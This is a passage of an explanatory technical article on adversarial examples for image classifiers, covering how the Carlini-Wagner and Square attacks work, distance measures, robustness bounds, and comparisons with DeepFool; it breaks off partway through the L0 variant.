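# The Carlini-Wagner and Square attacks: finding adversarial inputs with and without access to the model

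## Adversarial examples, distances and levels of access

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) and the Square Attack search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but that a classifier gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced C&W, which uses a network's gradients to search for the smallest change that causes an error. The Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues' *Square Attack* (2019), needs only the scores that the network returns. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.

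Researchers use both attacks mainly to test models, by searching for inputs that make them fail. Random testing is a poor substitute because it misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a vector $x$ of $hw$ numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white); a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network turns $x$ into one raw score per class, the logits $Z(x)$, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

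$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the network picks the first class.

The margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest other score:

$$m(x) = Z(x)_y - \max_{k \neq y} Z(x)_k$$

If the first class is correct, the margin here is 4 − 3 = 1. Once the margin falls below zero, the network misclassifies the input. The margin is useful to an attacker because it changes gradually, while the label stays the same until the margin crosses zero. An attacker who sees only probabilities loses little information, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

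Most experiments on these attacks use the same public image collections. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, as greyscale images of 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has small colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes. The undefended networks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) correctly labelled 99.3% of MNIST images, 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 78.0% of ImageNet images.

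### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them their name. A paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues from the same year is also often credited. Szegedy's group took an image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the nearest image to which the network would assign that label. They succeeded for every network and every sample they studied, with changes that were hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a set of unrelated, slightly altered pictures "ostrich".

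Guessing at random within a small neighbourhood of an image is a bad way to find adversarial examples. One small MNIST network misclassified every image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused errors on only 5% of images. The Square Attack makes random changes, but it keeps each one that lowers the margin and builds on it.

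Given a distance $D$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, an input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if $D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$ and $C(x') \neq y$. The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$. Some papers ignore the correct label $y$ and count any $x'$ that the network labels differently from $x$.

The definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, but whether this holds depends on $\varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which leaves no information for a classifier to use.

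An untargeted attack may produce any wrong label, so it succeeds as soon as the margin is negative. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class $t$, so it has to push the score of $t$ above all the others. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks, and reported results for random, easiest and hardest targets. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because untargeted ones can succeed through uninteresting errors, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. For a defence, withstanding untargeted attacks is a stronger claim than withstanding targeted ones.

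### Measuring the size of a change

Work on adversarial images mostly uses the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances. Changing a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9) gives the perturbation (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0).

- The $L_0$ distance counts the changed pixels. Here it is 2.
- The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
- The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, 0.4.

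The three distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Turning one black pixel of an MNIST image white gives a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 instead gives an $L_0$ distance of 784, an $L_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1. A limit on $L_\infty$ therefore permits faint changes to every pixel, while a limit on $L_0$ permits drastic changes to a few.

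Papers use different units for distance, which often causes confusion. Many state $L_\infty$ limits on the 0–255 scale of image files, so "$\varepsilon = 8$" on that scale is the same limit as "$\varepsilon = 8/255$" (about 0.031) on a 0–1 scale. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their 0.058 is an $L_2$ distance of about 1.6 on MNIST.

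None of these distances matches human perception well, as Carlini and Wagner conceded. Real attackers also don't have to keep their changes small by these measures. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change any number of bytes as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues still defend the distances because they make a claim of robustness precise enough to refute. They also argue that a model that fails against small $L_p$ changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although resisting small $L_p$ changes doesn't guarantee that it will resist the others.

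### The smallest change, or any change within a limit

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The condition on the right keeps the result a valid image of $n$ values. C&W is an attack of this type. (In its targeted form, the condition is $C(x+\delta) = t$.)

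A fixed-budget attack takes the limit $\varepsilon$ as given and looks for any perturbation within it that causes an error. The Square Attack does this by pushing the margin down:

$$\min_\delta m(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

It stops at the first negative margin and does not try to shrink the perturbation afterwards. Papers use different names for the two problems. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the terms "optimized" and "constrained" perturbations, while *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of over 100 attack implementations, uses "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget". Neither problem can usually be solved exactly, so practical attacks find approximate solutions.

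The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small step that increases the network's loss $L$ (the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce), moves the result back inside the limit if it has strayed out, and repeats. In the $L_\infty$ version each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

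where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the move back.

The choice of problem also determines what an experiment can measure. Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five correctly classified images finds errors at $L_2$ distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0. The median distance is 0.9. The same distances also give the robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly, at every limit $\varepsilon$. For example, it is 40% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20% at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. One run of a fixed-budget attack gives the robust accuracy at only one limit, so Dong and colleagues had to repeat such attacks, narrowing down $\varepsilon$ for each image, to find it at the others. But without gradients, searching for the smallest change takes significantly more queries, which is why Andriushchenko and colleagues left nearly all minimum-norm methods out of their comparison.

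Attack success rate also has more than one definition. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 45 of those, its robust accuracy is 45%. Dong and colleagues measure the success rate only over the 90 images the model originally labeled correctly, which gives 50%. Cinà and colleagues measure it over all 100 and count the ten that were already mislabeled as successes, which gives 55%.

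### What the attacker can see

| Access | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights and gradients | C&W, PGD |
| Score-based black-box | The class scores for each input submitted | Square Attack |
| Decision-based black-box | Only the predicted label for each input submitted | Boundary Attack |

An attacker with more access can still run attacks that need less. The weights are enough to compute the scores, and the scores are enough to find the label, so a white-box attacker can run the Square Attack. An attacker with only scores cannot run C&W in its original form, because it needs gradients computed from the weights. Besides the levels in the table, there is the transfer attack, which needs no access to the target while preparing the input. The attacker trains a substitute model and finds an input that fools it, and the same input often fools the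 target. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples carry over to networks with different architectures or different training images.

C&W is a white-box method. Carlini and Wagner state that their attacker has complete access to the network, and they justify this partly on the grounds that adversarial examples may transfer between models. Surveys and software libraries often list C&W beside black-box methods. Some of the confusion comes from ZOO, an early score-based attack that uses C&W's objective but estimates the gradients because it cannot compute them. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, puts white-box and black-box attacks of this sort in separate sections.

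Carlini and colleagues justify assuming a fully informed attacker by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography. Under this rule, a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works, because the design will probably leak.

The level of access also determines how to measure the effort an attack takes. For a black-box attacker the natural unit is the query, one input submitted and one answer received, because the model's owner may charge for queries, limit them or notice them. A white-box attacker runs a private copy, so the effort is measured in computing time. Cinà and colleagues also count "queries" for white-box attacks, but they mean forward and backward passes through the network, and a backward pass gives far more information than a black-box query. On MNIST it returns 784 numbers, one slope for each pixel, while a score query returns ten. It therefore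 makes little sense to compare C&W's passes directly with the Square Attack's queries.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Let $r(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest input that the network gets wrong. If an attack finds an error at distance 1.2, then $r(x)$ is at most 1.2, which anyone can verify by checking the adversarial example. If a mathematical proof rules out every error within distance 0.5, then $r(x)$ is at least 0.5. A failed attack changes neither bound, because it may have missed an adversarial example that exists.

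Attacks give upper bounds on robustness, and proofs give lower bounds. Proofs are much harder to obtain for neural networks, and Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that all attempts up to then had relied on approximations. Provable defences now exist for ImageNet, but most claims of robustness are still based on failed attacks. A defender has to show that no attack can work, because a single successful one refutes the defence.

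Results from Mądry and colleagues show how an upper bound comes down with effort. They used adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout training, here with PGD, and teaches it to label the resulting adversarial examples correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of $\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, the worst loss within the limit. They then attacked the finished MNIST network at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3:

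| PGD steps | Random starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All the rows describe the same network. Each figure is a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy, but only the last is of much interest. A better attack might lower the bound below 89.3%.

Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to treat an attack's failure as evidence of robustness. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. A defence that survives such a search deserves more credit than one that survives a single run with default settings, but the conjecture is unproven and doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients.

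That restriction matters because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. PGD and C&W can both fail on a model with masked gradients even when there are adversarial examples well within the distance limit. The Square Attack may find them because it doesn't use gradients.

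## How the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack works

C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that gives an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $t$. For the $L_2$ distance, the problem is

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Minimising the squared length gives the same answer as minimising the length, and the square is easier to differentiate. The condition on the label is harder to handle, because a label has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced this condition with a term that changes gradually, and they tested seven candidates for it.

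### L-BFGS and DeepFool

Szegedy and colleagues had already turned the condition on the label into a penalty in 2013. They minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss here is the network's training loss, computed as if $t$ were the correct label. It is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log F(x+\delta)_t$, which is large when the network gives $t$ a low probability and zero when it gives $t$ a probability of 1. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two parts. If $c$ is large, the image stays close to the original but may keep its old label. If $c$ is small, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than it has to be. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem for a series of values of $c$. (Their paper asks for the smallest $c$ that works, which looks like a slip. Since $c$ multiplies the distance,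 the closest image comes from the largest $c$ that works.)

They used a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose solver that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients, that accepts upper and lower limits on each variable. The procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not, so they claimed only an approximation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the method as reliable at finding adversarial examples, but too computationally demanding at the time for use inside a training loop.

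Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, did without a penalty. In a linear classifier the boundary between two classes is flat, so the shortest way to reach it is to go straight at it, at a right angle. If $g(x)$ is the score of the current class minus the score of another class, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x)$$

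DeepFool approximates the nonlinear network with a linear classifier around the current point. For every other class, it computes the smallest change that would reach the boundary with that class under this approximation. It applies the smallest of these changes and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

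DeepFool was much faster than L-BFGS and found smaller perturbations. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS, and its perturbations were 2.3% of the image's $L_2$ length, compared with 2.4%. On a small MNIST network, it took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with more than 4, and its perturbations were 20% of the image's length, compared with 25%.

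DeepFool always moves toward the nearest boundary, so it can't target a chosen class, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. It also takes the shortest step from its current point at each iteration, but these steps together may not form the shortest route from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

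### The C&W objective

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty approach but treated the choice of penalty as an open question. They looked for a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns the label $t$. The condition $C(x+\delta) = t$ then becomes $f(x+\delta) \leq 0$, and moving $f$ into the quantity to minimise gives

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

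Here $c$ multiplies the misclassification term, whereas in Szegedy's convention it multiplies the distance. A larger $c$ therefore puts more weight on reaching the target class.

Carlini and Wagner call the two problems equivalent, in the sense that for some $c$ they have the same optimal solution. Vakanski's (2024) university lecture *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models* compares $c$ to a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to build a constraint into an objective, but describes the new problem as only an approximation of the old one. Vakanski's description is safer in practice, because the equivalence concerns exact optima, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

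The term that Carlini and Wagner settled on compares logits:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\right)$$

This measures how far the target's logit trails the highest of the others, and it is zero once the target has caught up.

### A classifier with two pixels

A linear classifier shows what the objective does. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.5)$. The logit of its correct class (the source class) is $4x_1 + 3x_2$, and the logit of the target class is always 2.5. The source logit is 3.5, so the margin between the two is 1.

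After a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ the margin is $1 + 4\delta_1 + 3\delta_2$. As long as it stays positive, the objective is

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c\,(1 + 4\delta_1 + 3\delta_2)$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $\delta = (-2c, -1.5c)$. This change has length $2.5c$ and leaves a margin of $1 - 12.5c$, which reaches zero at $c = 0.08$.

| $c$ | Best change | Length | Margin left |
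|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (−0.04, −0.03) | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | (−0.08, −0.06) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | (−0.16, −0.12) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.16, −0.12) | 0.20 | 0 |

With $c$ below 0.08, the attack stops short of the boundary, because going further would add more to the distance term than it takes off the penalty. With any $c$ of 0.08 or more, the best change is (−0.16, −0.12), which puts the image exactly on the boundary. Past the boundary the misclassification term is zero, so going further only increases the distance term. The two logits tie on the boundary, so a real attack has to go slightly past it. DeepFool's formula gives the same change in one step because this classifier is linear.

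### Seven candidates for the misclassification term

Carlini and Wagner compared their seven candidates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ranking was the same on both, so they published only the MNIST results. The table gives the mean $L_2$ distance and, in brackets, the success rate over 1,000 random instances. $F$ stands for the softmax probabilities, $(a)^+$ means $\max(a, 0)$, and softplus$(a) = \log(1 + e^a)$ is a smooth version of $(a)^+$.

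| Term | Formula | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy plus a constant | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$ | softplus$(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
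| $f_5$ | unclear (see below) | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | softplus$(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The paper's formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ can't be right. It gives $f_1$ as $-\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1$, which rises as the network becomes more confident in the target class. Minimising it would move the image away from that class, so the loss needs the opposite sign. The paper gives $f_5$ as $-\log(2F_t - 2)$, but $F_t$ is a probability, so $2F_t - 2$ is never positive and its logarithm is undefined.

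The obvious correction to $f_5$ is $-\log(2F_t)$, which is zero when the target's probability is one half. This equals the cross-entropy minus $\log 2$ and has the same gradients as the corrected $f_1$, so the two should have produced the same distances. The distances differ (1.97 against 2.46 for the easiest target), so it remains unclear which function produced the $f_5$ row.

Carlini's *find bug in paper* later turned the seven formulas into a test of whether language models can spot mathematical errors in a paper. In the runs recorded in Carlini's *Initial Query* (2024), the answer that only $f_5$ is wrong fails the test, which is consistent with $f_1$ also being wrong.

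The distances in the table are averages over successful attacks only, so they can mislead. Against the hardest targets, $f_2$ has a mean of 2.93, less than half that of $f_6$, but it succeeded on only 18% of instances, presumably the easy ones. Cross-entropy never failed, and its perturbations were 25 to 29% longer than those of $f_6$, while $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ failed on about half of the random targets and around four-fifths of the hardest ones. The table therefore doesn't support Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy performed worst of the seven.

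#### Why probabilities make a poor guide

Carlini and Wagner explained the differences by tracking the target's logit along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, the logit changed almost linearly (the correlation was above 0.9). Softmax turns this nearly linear change into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability hardly changes near the original image and then climbs steeply near the boundary.

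The table below gives the slope of three terms, per unit of margin, as an image approaches the boundary for a model with two classes.

| Margin left | Target's probability | Slope of $0.5 - F_t$ | Slope of $-\log F_t$ | Slope of logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

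No single $c$ suits $f_4$, whose slope is in the third column. Carlini and Wagner argue this with the plain distance instead of the squared one. Moving by a small distance $\epsilon$ then adds $\epsilon$ to the objective and takes off $c$ times the slope times $\epsilon$, so the move pays only if $c$ is greater than 1 divided by the slope. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. To get going at all, $c$ must exceed about a million, while at the boundary a value of 2 would do. When they let the attack choose from constants between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{10}$, the average for $f_4$ was indeed $10^6$. With a constant that large, the distance term counts for almost nothing once the image has left its starting point, and gradient descent goes wherever $f_4$ falls fastest. (With the squared distance a small $c$ does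 allow some movement, but with such a faint slope the image stops almost at once.)

The logit difference avoids this problem because its slope stays about the same from the original image to the boundary. A $c$ that balances the two terms at the start therefore still balances them at the end.

The fourth column shows that the slope of cross-entropy in its usual form is greatest at the start, because the logarithm cancels the flattening. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner's statement that the argument for $f_1$ is similar, and the common explanation that cross-entropy fails because its gradient is tiny near the original image. With only two classes, cross-entropy is the same function as $f_7$ apart from the constant, and $f_7$ did nearly as well as $f_6$. With ten classes they differ, because cross-entropy takes all nine wrong classes into account and $f_7$ only the leading one. Cross-entropy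 may therefore use part of the perturbation to lower classes that already scored below the target. That could explain its longer perturbations, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Another drawback of cross-entropy is that it keeps falling after the target class has the highest logit, so a large $c$ pushes the image well past the boundary. For the two-pixel classifier at $c = 1$, the best change under cross-entropy has length 0.485, more than twice the 0.2 needed. The clipped logit difference gives a change of length 0.2 for every $c$ of 0.08 or more.

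### Choosing c

For a linear classifier, the smallest $c$ that works is $2m/\|\nabla m\|^2$, where $m$ is the margin. In the example this is $2 \times 1/25 = 0.08$. The value depends on the image, the target and the scale of the logits. A margin of 2 would double it to 0.16. Making every logit ten times larger would reduce it to 0.008, even though the boundary and the smallest perturbation would not change. Because a value of $c$ that suits one image or network can fail for another, C&W searches for a new one each time.

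The attack chooses $c$ by a form of binary search, lowering it after reaching the target class and raising it after failing. In the two-pixel example, the search starts at 0.5 and halves the interval each time. The attack succeeds at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, fails at 0.0625, succeeds at 0.094 and fails at 0.078, so the search approaches 0.08. One implementation, *l2 attack*, starts at 0.001.

The search over $c$ is needed because the gradient of a real network changes from place to place. In the example, any $c$ above the threshold has the same optimum, and the gradient is the same everywhere, so the direction in which $f$ falls fastest is also the shortest way to the boundary. In a real network, a large $c$ makes the first steps follow the steepest fall in $f$ and largely ignore the distance, so they may carry the image across a remote stretch of the boundary. The distance term then pulls the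 image back to the closest point on that stretch, and the attack misses a nearer adversarial example in another direction.

Plain gradient descent can also overshoot. With a step size of 0.01 and $c = 1$, the first step in the example is (−0.04, −0.03), a quarter of the way to the boundary. With $c = 100$, it is (−4, −3), 25 times the distance to the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with $f_6$ and values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the perturbations were then larger. For each image, they also compared the smallest $c$ that worked with the best $c$ they could find. The smallest gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. Choosing the smallest $c$ that works is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee the closest adversarial example.

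### Keeping pixel values in range

Every pixel value must still stay between 0 and 1. The version of L-BFGS that Szegedy and colleagues used handles such limits itself, but most gradient methods don't. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the limits.

Projection takes an ordinary step and then moves any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. This can work badly with optimisers that store information from earlier steps, because moving the values changes the image without updating that stored information.

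Clipping inside the objective lets values of $x+\delta$ go outside $[0, 1]$, but replaces $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. If a value has drifted up to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and it still receives 1.0 if the value moves to 1.29. The slope of $f$ is therefore zero there, which gives the optimiser no indication of whether lowering the value below 1 would help.

The change of variables, which C&W uses, removes the limits altogether. Instead of adjusting $\delta$, the optimiser adjusts a new variable $w$ that may take any value, and the image is

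$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, $w$ starts at (0, 0), which gives the original (0.5, 0.5), and ends near (−0.332, −0.245), which gives (0.34, 0.38). With this substitution the whole attack becomes a problem with no side conditions:

$$\min_w \left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

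A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite $w$, so the implementation stretches the scale slightly. The slope of tanh is small near the extremes (a small change in $w$ moves the pixel about 5,000 times less at $w = 5$ than at $w = 0$), but it never reaches zero, whereas the slope of a clipping function does.

The tanh substitution didn't produce closer adversarial examples than projection. With $f_6$ and random targets, the mean distance was 3.41 for projection, 3.47 for tanh and 4.11 for clipping. The substitution's advantage is that it works with any optimiser, including those that projection can disrupt.

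### Optimiser, restarts and cost

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each variable using running averages of its recent gradients. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but they chose Adam because it found them much faster.

Any of these methods can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small step makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. C&W therefore runs gradient descent from several random starting points, for a fixed number of steps each. It draws these points uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

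To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each attack and ran Adam for 10,000 steps at each value, a total of 200,000 gradient steps per attack. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps, and they ran the full 10,000 only for completeness.

Software libraries run far fewer steps by default. The defaults in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* are five values of $c$ and 1,000 steps for each, a total of 5,000, which is one-fortieth of the number in the original study. "C&W" results in two papers may therefore come from searches of very different strength, and the weaker search may overstate how much an input must change before the model misclassifies it.

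### Confidence and rounding

With the objective as described so far, the attack stops as soon as the target class draws level. To get a more decisive error, Carlini and Wagner added a confidence parameter $\kappa$ (kappa):

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The term now keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds all the others by $\kappa$. The target is then $e^\kappa$ times as likely as the next most likely class, which is 2.7 times for $\kappa = 1$ and 148 times for $\kappa = 5$. A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger perturbation. With $\kappa = 1$, the two-pixel attack has to lower the margin from 1 to −1, so the change doubles to (−0.32, −0.24), with length 0.4. Because $\kappa$ is in units of logits, the same value is a stricter requirement for a network with small logits than for one with large ones.

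Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 when they wanted the smallest perturbation. Higher values are useful mainly for producing adversarial examples that also fool other networks.

The last step is to round the pixel values, because the optimiser works with continuous values but image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding can undo the attack. When it does, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the image fools the model again. This search never failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments.

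Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly matters when pixels change by 10% but matters a great deal for perturbations as small as C&W's. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and rounding them all typically moves the image by an $L_2$ distance of about 0.06, while C&W's perturbations for the easiest target averaged only 0.17. The effect is stronger on ImageNet, where the network took images of 268,203 values and the mean distance for the easiest target was 0.32. Spread evenly, that distance is a change of about 0.16 per value on the 0–255 scale, which rounding would remove completely. A whole-number image at that distance can differ from the original in at most about 6,700 values. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the network.

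### Results against DeepFool

Carlini and Wagner compared the finished attack with their own reimplementation of DeepFool on three undefended networks. The MNIST network classified 99.5% of ordinary images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 80%. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, which others had trained, and attacked 1,000 images that it had labelled correctly. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the measure for comparing them is the mean $L_2$ distance.

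| Images | DeepFool, any wrong class | C&W, easiest target | C&W, random target | C&W, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

(Distances from the study of the seven objectives don't belong beside these. For random MNIST targets, $f_6$ averaged 3.47 in that study, against 1.76 here.)

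DeepFool accepts any wrong class, so it is fairest to compare it with C&W aimed at the easiest wrong class. DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as long on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner summarise their $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks as achieving 2 to 10 times lower distortion than earlier ones, which slightly overstates the $L_2$ result on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, C&W reached even the hardest of the nine wrong classes with a smaller change than DeepFool needed to reach any of them.

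The mean CIFAR-10 distance for the easiest target is somewhat too low, because Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images whether or not the network had labelled them correctly. An image that already has a wrong label needs no change. The network is 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the distances are zero. Without them the mean would be roughly 0.21, still about a quarter of DeepFool's 0.85.

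The changes are also hard to see. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found almost all the altered digits visually indistinguishable from the originals, with a 7 turned into a 6 as one of the few exceptions. They also started from a completely black image and made the network recognise each of the ten digits in it, although a person could make out none of them. (The digit 1 needed no change, because the network already labelled the black image as a 1.)

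C&W finds smaller perturbations than earlier attacks but takes more computing time. Finding the easiest target means attacking every wrong class in turn, which takes nine runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes instead, so their figures for the easiest and hardest targets there are approximations. They estimated that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, but did not publish exact times because they had optimised some implementations more than others. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker or for someone testing a finished model, but too slow for adversarial training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) still ranked C&W as the best attack for small $L_2$ perturbations, but described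 it as impractical for adversarial training because it needs so many iterations.

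## C&W for other distances and for speech, and its faster successors

The C&W objective adds a distance to a misclassification term, so gradient descent needs a useful slope from both. The squared $L_2$ distance has slope $2\delta_i$ at each pixel $i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to that pixel, so it pushes hardest against the largest changes. The $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ distances have no such slope, so Carlini and Wagner built a separate procedure for each.

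### L0: freezing pixels one at a time

A pixel adds 1 to the $L_0$ distance whether it changes by 0.01 or by 0.9. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at an unchanged pixel, where the count jumps, and an optimiser can't tell from it which pixels to put back. Carlini and Wagner use their $L_2$ attack to find the pixels that matter least:

1. Run the $L_2$ attack on the pixels it may still change (at first, all of them).
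2. Estimate how much each pixel contributes to the error, by multiplying its change by the slope of the misclassification term at that pixel.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the $L_2$ attack fails, and keep the last adversarial example it found.

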